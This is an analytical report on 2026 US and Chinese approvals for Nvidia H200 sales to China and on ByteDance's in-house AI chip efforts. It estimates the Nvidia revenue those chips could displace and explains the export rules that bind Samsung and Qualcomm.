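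George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, predicted in Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) that the Chinese government would soften its line on Nvidia. At first it took a harder line. On 13 January, the day BIS released its rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter China. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now" in Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The authorities gave no reasons, though they were discussing exemptions for universities and research. Suppliers of H200 parts, who had been working around the clock for deliveries as early as March, paused production, according to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times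 report.

Two weeks later the government made an exception for the largest companies. Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say* (2026) cites three people for the approval, two of whom said ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could together buy more than 400,000 H200s. Other companies joined a queue for approval. On 30 January, Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* cited sources who said the industry and commerce ministries had approved DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, along with the first three companies, but the NDRC was still deciding on conditions.

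At $27,000 each, the first batch of 400,000 H200s for all three companies would cost $10.8 billion. ByteDance alone reportedly hoped to spend 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) on H200s in 2026, enough for about 520,000 chips at that price.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in Taipei on 29 January that his company had not heard of any approval and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. His remark is consistent with the reports, since the ministries could have told the buyers but not Nvidia. Another source told Reuters that the Chinese licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet using them to place orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*.

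### What was still missing on 11 February

In early February the main obstacle on the US side was the licence conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* summarises a Financial Times report that the Commerce Department had finished its analysis but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions. Reuters then reported, in the article The Standard carried, that the US government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve a licence for ByteDance. Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including the KYC requirement as drafted. Nvidia replied that KYC was "not the issue" and that it could not accept or reject conditions on its own, because its customers would have to comply with them. It wanted commercially practical terms.

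At a hearing on 10 February, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked out the terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them, Alper and Lawder report. If so, the departments had settled their differences by then, and the remaining dispute was with Nvidia and its customers.

The table shows the position of a ByteDance order the next day.

| Step | Who decides | Position on 11 February 2026 |
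|---|---|---|
| US export licence | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy | Government willing to approve; no reported agreement on conditions |
| Test in the US | Independent laboratory | Rule in force; no reported shipment to test |
| 25% tariff | US customs | In force; due when the chips enter the US |
| Chinese purchase approval | Industry and commerce ministries | Reportedly granted |
| Conditions on that approval | NDRC | Not final, according to the latest reports |
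| Entry into China | Chinese customs | No report that the January block had ended |
| Firm order | ByteDance | None reported |

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million chips by December, but these were probably requests or provisional orders. TrendForce reported at the end of January that Nvidia had not received any H200 orders from China, and the Financial Times found in February that customers were waiting to learn the licence terms.

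It is also unclear whether the US had granted a licence by 11 February. NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, disclosed that the US government granted a licence in February for "small amounts" of H200s to specific customers in China, but did not give the day or name the customers. A US official confirmed to Congress later that month that no chips had arrived, according to Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026).

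### The argument in Washington

Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that selling older chips to China would earn money for Nvidia and the government while keeping Chinese developers on US software, according to Wang and Delach in *Acceleration or Autonomy*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

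Some White House officials also thought the export controls had largely failed. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, reports that they believed China's refusal of the H20 had helped Huawei, which no longer had to compete with that chip. They hoped the H200 was good enough for China to accept. Officials described it as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it nothing.

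Critics feared that the sales would greatly increase Chinese computing power. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that the gap in computing resources was almost certainly the largest US advantage in AI. He quoted Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that Blackwell was five times faster than the H200 at inference but only about 1.5 times faster at training. By that estimate, a Chinese company with enough H200s would not be far behind in training hardware.

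Other critics focused on China's military. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said China would use the chips to strengthen its armed forces and surveillance. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced a bill to give Congress 30 days' notice of each such licence, but Congress had not passed it. Mast nevertheless defended parts of the BIS rule at a hearing on 14 January, noting that it excluded military users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Bill Huizenga, another Republican, welcomed the rule but warned that its value would depend on how well it was enforced.

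The revenue at stake was modest. If Chinese companies bought all 400,000 approved chips at $27,000 each, Nvidia's sales would be $10.8 billion, equal to 5% of its total revenue in the year to January 2026, and the US government would collect about $2.7 billion. The increase in computing power would be proportionally larger. The H200 is six times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic, so 400,000 of them would match about 2.4 million H20s, several times what ByteDance reportedly had in H20s and other weaker Nvidia chips.

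The case for keeping China dependent is stronger if H200s would replace Huawei's chips than if they would add to them. Chinese AI chips were in short supply in early 2026, so companies would probably have used H200s in addition to everything Huawei could supply, which favours the critics in the short run. Supporters would have a better case once Huawei had chips to spare, but by then the Chinese government could stop approving Nvidia's.

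### The argument in China

Angela Wang and Isabella Delach, student analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, studied how Chinese commentators debated the H200. Their sources include statements by Chinese officials, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, the state-run Economic Daily, the financial newspaper Securities Times and the news site The Paper. Wang and Delach describe a choice between faster AI development now and independence from US technology later.

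The argument for buying is that Chinese companies lack computing power for training. Securities Times reported that chips such as the H100 and H200 were still preferred for training. According to a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the chip then available to China could not meet the needs of trillion-parameter models. Wang and Delach call that chip the H200, but they must mean the H20, because it was the only one of the two that Nvidia could then hope to sell to China.

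They found four arguments against buying:

- **Unreliable supply.** After the sudden halt to H20 exports in April 2025, Economic Daily argued, a temporary loosening could not restore trust.
- **Harm to Chinese chipmakers.** Huawei and its Chinese rivals need customers and experience of running their chips at scale, and each H200 sale would take some of both away.
- **Security.** China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which could let outsiders spy on a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that there were any.
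- **Software.** The more Chinese developers write for Nvidia's CUDA, the more it costs them to move to an alternative such as Huawei's CANN.

The fourth objection was to dependence on US software. Huang and Sacks wanted Chinese developers to keep using it, and People's Daily gave that as a reason to build a Chinese replacement.

Wang and Delach conclude that in the most authoritative commentary, the main danger is renewed dependence. Their study shows what the arguments were but not how widely people held them, because they don't explain how they chose the articles or how many they read. Several of the texts also date from July and August 2025 and concern the H20. State newspapers are better evidence of official thinking than of what companies wanted, and ByteDance and Alibaba had already asked Nvidia for large orders. Wang and Delach also say the beliefs in this commentary guided the government's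 cautious handling of the H200, which is plausible but hard to establish from commentary alone.

People closer to the industry were more willing to buy. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, told Reuters that leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia for training and that he expected large but "low-key" purchases. The China Semiconductor Industry Association represents the chipmakers that imports would hurt, but its vice chairman, Wei Shaojun, said imports could relieve the pressure of demand, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*.

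MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that the Chinese government was letting a few major AI developers buy H200s while steering other companies towards Huawei and Cambricon. This looks most like rationing, since bargaining would not explain the January block and protecting Chinese chipmakers would not explain the approvals that followed.

ByteDance could therefore expect to get some H200s, probably fewer than it wanted, and might have to buy a quota of Chinese chips alongside them. The government had discussed such a quota by the end of January, but it was unclear whether a chip that ByteDance designed and Samsung manufactured in South Korea would count towards it.

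## How much Nvidia business the planned chips could replace

If ByteDance had made 100,000 SeedChips in 2026 and each had done the work of an H200, the chips could have replaced about $2.5 billion of Nvidia sales, roughly 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue. The real figure was probably much lower, because SeedChip was only for inference and ByteDance might not have received H200s for that work anyway. ByteDance published no specifications for the chip, so any estimate has to assume how fast it was.

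### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt at once. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that prefill resembles training and that computing power often limits its speed. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth usually limits speed because the chip rereads the parameters for each token.

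Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe the difference with the roofline model, a formula for the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

Speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak computing power, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the task performs for each byte it reads. A chip can reach its peak only if I is at least P ÷ B. For the H200, P ÷ B is 989.5 trillion operations per second divided by 4.8 trillion bytes per second, or about 206 operations per byte. Decoding for one user at 16-bit precision takes about one operation per byte, so it leaves more than 99% of the H200's computing power idle.

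Operators raise I by generating answers for many users each time the chip reads the parameters. The gain is limited because each conversation also has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, and the chip has to read every cache separately. Patel and Singh calculate that a 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs a cache of about 43 gigabytes, or 30% of an H200's memory.

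ByteDance has already assigned different chips to different parts of inference. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance's Seed team and Peking University, describes a system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. By the paper's figures, the H20 offers 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth as the H800 for the same money, but less than half as much computing power. The system also splits decode, running the steps that read the caches on the H20 and the steps that need more arithmetic on the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip. This produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of hardware cost as existing systems. ByteDance could likewise use SeedChip for the steps it handled best, even if it was much worse than an H200 at everything else.

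The H20 is also a reasonable stand-in for SeedChip, since the South China Morning Post reported that a ByteDance processor matched it. The table compares the H20 with the H200 on a 35-billion-parameter model that occupies 70 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Each request has a 571-token prompt and a 159-token answer, the medians Zhu and colleagues found in ByteDance's traffic, and each chip decodes for 32 users at once.

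| Work | H200 time per request | H20 time per request | H20's share of an H200's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | 0.040 s | 0.270 s | 0.15 |
| Decode only | 0.072 s | 0.085 s | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.113 s | 0.355 s | 0.32 |

These times assume both chips reach their advertised speeds, and they leave out the cache reads. On those assumptions, an H20-class SeedChip would do 85% of an H200's work if ByteDance used it only for decode, but about a third if it handled whole requests. The advantage in decode also shrinks with more users, because the H20 runs out of computing power at about 36 users and the H200 at about 206. An operator that can fill larger batches therefore gets more from the H200.

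### Why training is harder to replace

In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and repeatedly exchange their results, so slow links delay all of them. Inference for a large model also needs several chips, but Ma and Patterson explain that during decode the chips exchange small, frequent messages, for which low latency matters more than high bandwidth. A network that suits decode may therefore be poor for training.

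Training also needs mature software, because a run lasts for weeks and researchers keep changing the model. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs worse than its specifications suggest. Its TPP of 12,800, which Cao takes from Bernstein, is about 80% of the H200's. Yet McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it delivered only 60% of the performance of the H100, which has the same computing power as the H200.

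The barrier is falling, however. *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that ByteDance completed the pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and expects to use the experience for larger runs. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training. SeedChip may not be able to do the same work, since Reuters described it as an inference chip.

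McGuire expected Chinese companies to use H200s mainly for training. If ByteDance did so, SeedChip would compete with only the minority of H200s that the company wanted for inference.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026) quotes Forbes as counting over 4 million CUDA developers and more than 3,000 applications optimised for it. Every major framework for building AI models works with CUDA. Nvidia's sustainability report points out that when the company improves its libraries and compilers, chips that customers already own get faster. A company with its own chip has to make those improvements itself.

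ByteDance relied on CUDA for training and inference, according to TweakTown's *TikTok parent company ByteDance to have 2 custom AI chips*, which covered its earlier plan to use TSMC. To move a model to SeedChip, engineers would need new kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip) and a compiler to translate the model into them. They would also need software for passing data between chips and tools for finding faults. They would then have to check that the model's answers were as good as before, and repeat some of this work whenever the Seed team changed the model's design.

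Zhu and colleagues found Nvidia's standard communication library too slow for their system and wrote a replacement of about 9,900 lines, which moved 4.2 times as much data. The new library uses Nvidia technology to send data straight from a GPU to the network, so ByteDance would have to rewrite at least that part for SeedChip. But the project shows that ByteDance has engineers who can do such work, and that it was already willing to replace Nvidia's software when that improved performance.

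At ByteDance's scale, the software team would probably add little to the cost of each chip. If the team cost $100 million a year, an illustrative figure, it would add $1,000 to each of 100,000 chips, or about $290 to each of 350,000. An H200 costs around $27,000. Delay is a bigger problem, because a chip that gets good software a year late has to compete with newer hardware. Ma and Patterson warn, from their experience with chips that compute inside memory, that hardware advantages are irrelevant if software can't easily use them.

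These costs matter less for inference, where ByteDance could tune one version of Doubao carefully and then run it billions of times. Patel and Singh likewise conclude that custom chips do best on stable, high-volume work.

### The estimate

A simple formula gives the revenue Nvidia would lose:

Revenue replaced = N × r × P × q

N is the number of SeedChips, r is the share of an H200's work that each one does, and P is the price of an H200. q is the chance that ByteDance would otherwise have bought H200s for that work and received them.

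The best source for the price is Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), which gives about $27,000 per chip, depending on order size. It also gives 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, or about $26,000 per chip. The table uses a round $25,000. At $27,000, every figure would be 8% higher.

| SeedChips (N) | Share of an H200's work (r) | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
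| 100,000 | 0.2 | $0.50bn | $0.25bn | $0.10bn |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | $1.25bn | $0.63bn | $0.25bn |
| 100,000 | 1 | $2.50bn | $1.25bn | $0.50bn |
| 350,000 | 0.2 | $1.75bn | $0.88bn | $0.35bn |
| 350,000 | 0.5 | $4.38bn | $2.19bn | $0.88bn |
| 350,000 | 1 | $8.75bn | $4.38bn | $1.75bn |

NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to 25 January 2026, including $193.7 billion from data centres. The highest estimate of the business that 100,000 chips could replace, $2.5 billion, is 1.2% of total revenue. The highest estimate for 350,000 chips is 4.1%. These shares soon shrank because Nvidia was growing quickly. Its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, so $2.5 billion was less than three days' sales.

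The loss would be larger relative to Nvidia's business in China. Chinese customers spent $25.0 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2025, and the largest figures would be 10% and 35% of that. Chinese companies had also reportedly ordered two million H200s, which SiliconANGLE (2025) valued at $54 billion. The largest figures would be about 5% and 16% of that amount.

An r of 1 is unlikely, because an H20-class chip would reach only 0.85 even if it did nothing but decode. In November 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026) cited a report that the chip had performed worse than expected, which made the low values more plausible.

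### Why the chance of getting H200s matters so much

A low q means that most of the work SeedChip did would never have gone to Nvidia. Suppose ByteDance made 100,000 chips with an r of 0.5. They would do the work of $1.25 billion worth of H200s, but if q was 0.2, Nvidia would lose only $250 million to them. Nvidia would have lost the other $1 billion to government restrictions or other suppliers even without SeedChip. The less likely the two governments were to allow H200 sales to China, the less revenue SeedChip could take from Nvidia, although ByteDance would need the chip more.

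In February 2026, q was low. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that month that it had earned nothing from its H200 licence and did not know whether China would allow any imports. It assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China in its forecast for the next quarter, and again in the forecast it published in August, so SeedChip could not reduce either forecast. ByteDance also had reason to hesitate to buy H200s, because Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, and the buyer's money would be tied up if customs stopped the delivery.

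Approval alone would not bring q close to 1 if the Chinese government rationed H200s. If the 400,000 it reportedly approved in January were split equally three ways, ByteDance would get about 133,000. Its budget for Nvidia chips would pay for about 520,000, so it would be almost 390,000 short. Even 350,000 SeedChips as good as H200s would not make up that shortfall, so ByteDance would still buy its full allocation and Nvidia would lose no sales.

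SeedChip might also replace other Chinese chips. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, reports that ByteDance planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips* includes an assessment that Chinese inference chips are good value in specific uses. If ByteDance would otherwise have used an Iluvatar chip for a job, q for that job is zero, however many H200s the government lets in.

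### Checking the estimate against ByteDance's budget

The estimate can be roughly checked against the 2026 budget that Mo and colleagues attributed to one unnamed source. More than half of the 160 billion yuan ($22 billion) budget, or at least $11 billion, was for Nvidia chips and SeedChip together. Nvidia's share would be about $14 billion, based on a separate report that ByteDance planned to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips if China allowed H200 sales.

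The cost of making SeedChip is unknown, but Nvidia's accounts provide a basis for a guess. Making its products cost Nvidia 29% of their selling price in the year to January 2026. At that ratio, an H200 costs about $7,800 to make. If each SeedChip cost the same, 100,000 would cost about $780 million, or under 6 billion yuan. Design costs and the memory shortage could raise this considerably, but ByteDance could still afford the chips without cutting its planned Nvidia purchases.

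The budget therefore fits the smaller losses in the table better than the largest ones. A loss of $1.25 billion would be about 9% of ByteDance's planned spending on Nvidia chips, which the company could easily have allowed for in the budget. A loss of $8.75 billion would be more than 60%. That is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's intention to spend more on Nvidia chips than the year before, so the largest figure could apply only to later years.

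### The case for a permanent loss

The estimate for 2026 could understate the long-term damage to Nvidia. TechRadar's *Chinese firm that created TikTok now wants to build an AI accelerator* describes ByteDance's in-house chips as another long-term headwind for Nvidia. Once ByteDance has written the software for one SeedChip, a second generation with a similar design would need much less new work. ByteDance would then have little reason to move Doubao back to CUDA, even if the US and Chinese governments approved every H200 it wanted.

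In that case, q would no longer limit Nvidia's loss. If ByteDance made 350,000 chips a year with an r of 0.5, and could otherwise have bought H200s freely, Nvidia would lose about $4.4 billion a year. That is 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, but almost a third of what ByteDance planned to spend with it. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, because Reuters did not report that 350,000 was a yearly rate.

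A working chip could also lower q. Chinese officials told companies in January 2026 not to buy H200s unless necessary, and a company with a good inference chip of its own would find it harder to show that it needed Nvidia's. ByteDance could also use its chip to bargain for a lower price, which would reduce Nvidia's revenue from the H200s it did sell.

US export rules make a permanent loss more likely because they limit how good the chips Nvidia offers can be. Fortune noted in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers might soon have better products than Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. ByteDance can improve SeedChip with each generation, so if the US limit stays near the H200, r will rise. If the US government allowed newer chips, r would fall sharply. Nvidia cites benchmarks in which Blackwell Ultra performs up to 50 times better than the Hopper generation on AI agents. This is the seller's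 best case, but even a much smaller gap could make an H20-class chip too expensive to run.

China Insights Consultancy, which Yicai Global cites, predicts that Chinese demand for inference chips will approach 1.2 trillion yuan ($180 billion) a year by 2030. If companies as large as ByteDance met most of their own needs by then, Nvidia would lose far more than the 2026 estimate, though it could still sell them chips for training.

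## What it takes to make the chips, and how the project has gone

ByteDance's chip project fell behind the targets that Reuters reported in February 2026. That November, the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that an accelerator ByteDance designed had reached tape-out but performed worse than expected, and that the company was working on a successor. There is no public evidence of a contract with Samsung, and the only claim of volume production has no named source. US export rules would also have limited a chip made with one of Samsung's modern processes to about a tenth of the H200's computing power.

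### From design to data centre

Engineers designing a chip first decide how many arithmetic units it will have and how much memory to place near them. They then describe the circuits in code, simulate them and turn the code into a physical layout. Much of the effort goes into checking the design before tape-out, when it is sent to be manufactured.

After tape-out, the foundry builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, so this takes about three months. A packaging plant then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. If the accelerator uses HBM, the plant mounts the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with wiring fine enough for thousands of connections. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the server.

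Engineers test the first finished packages, called samples, at different speeds and temperatures and measure how well real models perform on them. If the samples pass, the foundry starts making production wafers. The table gives rough times for an advanced accelerator.

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Design and checking | 18 months to 3 years |
| Tape-out to packaged samples | 3 to 6 months |
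| Testing of samples | 3 to 6 months |
| Corrected design and new samples, if needed | 3 to 6 months more |
| Production wafers | 3 to 4 months |
| Packaging with HBM and final tests | 1 to 2 months |
| Assembly into servers and installation | 1 to 3 months |

On these figures, production chips are finished 10 to 18 months after tape-out if the first samples work, and 13 to 24 months after if they don't. An article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点*, gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time from final design to volume production. Google took only 15 months to get its first TPU from the start of design to use in data centres, but that chip was simpler, used an older manufacturing process and had no HBM.

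Programmers work on the software alongside all of this. They can start before tape-out on an emulator, a machine that imitates the unfinished chip but runs very slowly. They need sample chips for the final tuning.

### Whether the February schedule was plausible

To receive samples by the end of March, ByteDance would normally have had to send its design to a foundry between late September and late December 2025. But on 11 February, Reuters reported that manufacturing talks with Samsung were still under way. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out circuits, so moving a finished design from one to another takes months of work. Most likely, Samsung was already making the samples and the talks were about volume, price and memory. Shaik wrote that Samsung would provide the samples, but Mo and colleagues reported only that ByteDance aimed to receive them.

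Testing, production and packaging would have taken another 7 to 12 months, so the first production chips would have been ready between late October 2026 and late March 2027. ByteDance could have saved up to three months by starting production wafers before it finished testing, at the risk of having to discard them. Making 100,000 chips by December was therefore possible, but only if the first samples worked and the tests went quickly. If 鲍's figure of 18 to 24 months is right, volume production would not have begun before spring 2027.

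ByteDance seems to be planning for the best case. The company wants to finish designing a new central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a server, by early 2027 at the latest and to mass-produce it in the second half of that year, according to *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026). That leaves roughly six to eleven months between finishing the design and starting mass production.

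Factory space was a smaller problem than time. A large foundry processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. If each die measured 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H200's, a standard wafer would hold around 65 of them. If half worked, making 100,000 chips would take about 3,100 wafers. With dies of 230 square millimetres and a 70% yield, it would take about 550.

HBM and packaging parts were harder to get. If each chip used four HBM stacks, ByteDance would have needed 400,000 stacks during a severe memory shortage. By September substrates were scarce too. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, describes ByteDance, Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, the Chinese chipmaker Hygon and packaging companies scrambling for them. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. That is more than 60%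 of its reported AI budget for 2026, and spending that much makes sense only if ByteDance expects to use far more custom chips than it planned in February.

### What Samsung may make for a Chinese designer

US export rules apply to Samsung's factories in South Korea because those factories use US equipment and software. A chip made there that counts as an advanced AI chip needs a US licence to go to China, or to a Chinese company in many other countries.

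The strictest class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they are densely built. A second class covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, was just outside both classes.

A chip can be slow enough to escape these limits and still be off-limits to a Chinese designer. In January 2025, after dies from TSMC had turned up in Huawei's AI chips, BIS issued its rule on due diligence for advanced chips. It covers logic chips that a foundry produces "using the '16/14 nanometer node' or below", or with non-planar transistors, which means almost any process that a competitive accelerator would use. The foundry has to presume that such a chip belongs in the strictest class, even if the customer says it is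 slower. As published, the rule gives three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer. A company whose parent has its headquarters in China can't be an authorised designer.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms that the chip is under 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, this limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

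Samsung could use the second way, since it has its own packaging lines in South Korea. But the rule estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process, which usually overstates the count. A 5-nanometre process fits roughly 130 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 230 square millimetres, less than a third the size of the H200's.

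The density test also limits a die that small. With a TPP of 1,600, its performance density would be about 7, which would put it in the strictest class, so its TPP has to stay below 1,600. That limit is a tenth of the H200's TPP and about two thirds of the H20's. An older process would allow a larger die with a TPP of up to almost 2,400, but the chip would use more electricity for the same work.

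BIS could license a faster chip, but it would start from a presumption of denial, because the easier review for the H200 doesn't cover chips shipped from South Korea. ByteDance could therefore get permission to buy an H200 more easily than to have Samsung make a ByteDance-designed chip with a fraction of the H200's computing power.

### What Samsung may supply in memory

A BIS rule of December 2024 also restricts standalone HBM. It controls stacks whose "memory bandwidth density", the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres, a density of nearly 7, and BIS noted that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

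The HBM control does not cover memory packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Samsung could therefore package HBM with a ByteDance processor in South Korea and ship the finished chip to China, if the processor met the other limits. It could not send ByteDance separate HBM stacks without a licence, so ByteDance could not use the deal to get HBM for an accelerator made by a Chinese foundry. If ByteDance mainly wanted Samsung's memory, as Farooqui suggested, the rules would have let it buy ordinary server memory freely but HBM only inside finished chips.

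These limits hurt an inference chip less than a training chip, because none of the published thresholds caps a processor's memory bandwidth. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 and three HBM3 stacks would have about half the H200's bandwidth. On the 35-billion-parameter model where the H20 did 85% of an H200's decode work, this chip would do about 50%. If it handled whole requests rather than only decoding, it would do about 20% of an H200's work.

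The US government could still close this gap without a new rule. It restricted the H20 through a letter to Nvidia that also covered any other Nvidia chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and there is no public record of one to Samsung about ByteDance.

### From the first hires to the Samsung talks

Sources give different start dates for ByteDance's chip work. TechNode, summarising LatePost, says the company started building its AI chip team in 2019. 鲍 dates the chip programme to 2020, while Mo and colleagues wrote that ByteDance's efforts went back "to at least 2022", when it began hiring in earnest. The dates are compatible if a small team worked for a few years before the company expanded it. According to 鲍, more than 500 people were working on AI chips and about 200 on CPUs by mid-2026.

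The first public sign of outside help came in June 2024, when ByteDance and Broadcom were reported to have discussed a 5-nanometre AI processor that TSMC would make. The two companies had not yet reached a deal, and their existing business was largely in servers and networking equipment, according to Fortune. The proposed chip was to comply with US export rules, but those rules changed seven months later, when BIS introduced the presumption about Chinese designs. A foundry would then have found it much harder to accept a 5-nanometre chip from ByteDance that was large enough to compete with Nvidia's, unless Broadcom counted as its designer.

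No report explains what happened to that plan. Shaik treats the Samsung chip as the Broadcom project with a new foundry. Mo and colleagues mention the earlier work with Broadcom but don't say that Broadcom had any part in SeedChip or that Samsung had replaced TSMC. ByteDance could equally have dropped the Broadcom design and started again with its own engineers.

### What Qualcomm was working on

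Reports from May and June 2026 linked Qualcomm to two separate chips for ByteDance, an AI accelerator and a CPU. One source also mentioned a third, for processing video.

| Report | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 26 May | Millions of custom AI chips from Qualcomm | Deal reached |
| Bloomberg, 26 May | A chip design that ByteDance had already completed | Qualcomm to make it ready for production |
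| Reuters, 24 June | Custom chips; video processing units, according to one source | In talks |
| South China Morning Post, 29 June | ByteDance's next CPU | Collaborating |

The custom AI chips are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are built for one kind of work. ByteDance planned to use them for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* separates this purchase from the second part of the agreement, in which Qualcomm would take ByteDance's own design into volume production. Singh noted at the time that Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report.

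Four weeks later, Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance* said the talks might not lead to a finished chip and that ByteDance could choose other partners. This seems to contradict Bloomberg, but ByteDance may have agreed to buy Qualcomm's chips while the two companies were still negotiating over design work. One of Reuters' sources said the talks were about video processing units, which compress and convert video, and that mass production was planned for the end of the year. Constantin thought that schedule was ambitious for a chip whose design was not final.

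ByteDance's CPU would replace chips from Intel and AMD, and would do little to reduce the company's need for Nvidia accelerators. Intel and AMD had raised CPU prices by 10% to 35% in recent months, and Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months. ByteDance has used an early version of its CPU in its own data centres since late 2025, one of Chen's sources said, and it wanted Qualcomm's help to speed up the next one and secure foundry capacity. techsoda1's *ByteDance傳推進自研CPU與高通AI晶片合作,擴大AI基礎設施布局* treats the CPU and the ASIC purchase as separate projects.

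Some coverage confused ByteDance's AI accelerator with its CPU. One headline for the TechRadar article *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) promised an AI accelerator "within months", but the timetable and Qualcomm's role match the CPU that Chen had described a week earlier.

Bloomberg's report did not identify the design that ByteDance had already completed. It may have been the video chip or SeedChip, but not the new CPU, which was still unfinished a month later. If it was SeedChip, ByteDance was looking for another way to produce it after the talks with Samsung.

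鲍 attributes Qualcomm's role to its influence at TSMC, where it is a large customer. Another explanation is the rule on Chinese designs. BIS's original list of approved designers included Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company that ByteDance approached later in the year. If Qualcomm counts as the designer, the 30-billion-transistor limit no longer applies, and a foundry could make a full-sized chip with about the same computing power as an H20. This would also help with the CPU, because the rule's presumption covers all advanced logic chips. It is less clear who counts as the designer when ByteDance has drawn up the chip and Qualcomm only prepares it for production. The performance limits would apply in either case, and The Next Web reports that ByteDance was designing its own chip to stay within them.

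### The chip that fell short

LatePost's November report is the most detailed account so far of how the accelerator turned out. ByteDance based the chip on Google's TPU, hoping to improve performance and power efficiency on its own AI workloads. The core of a TPU is a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so each number fetched from memory is used in many multiplications. This saves energy, but the software has to keep the grid full. A chip with a high peak speed can still run slowly when batches are small or the model's layers don't fit the grid well.

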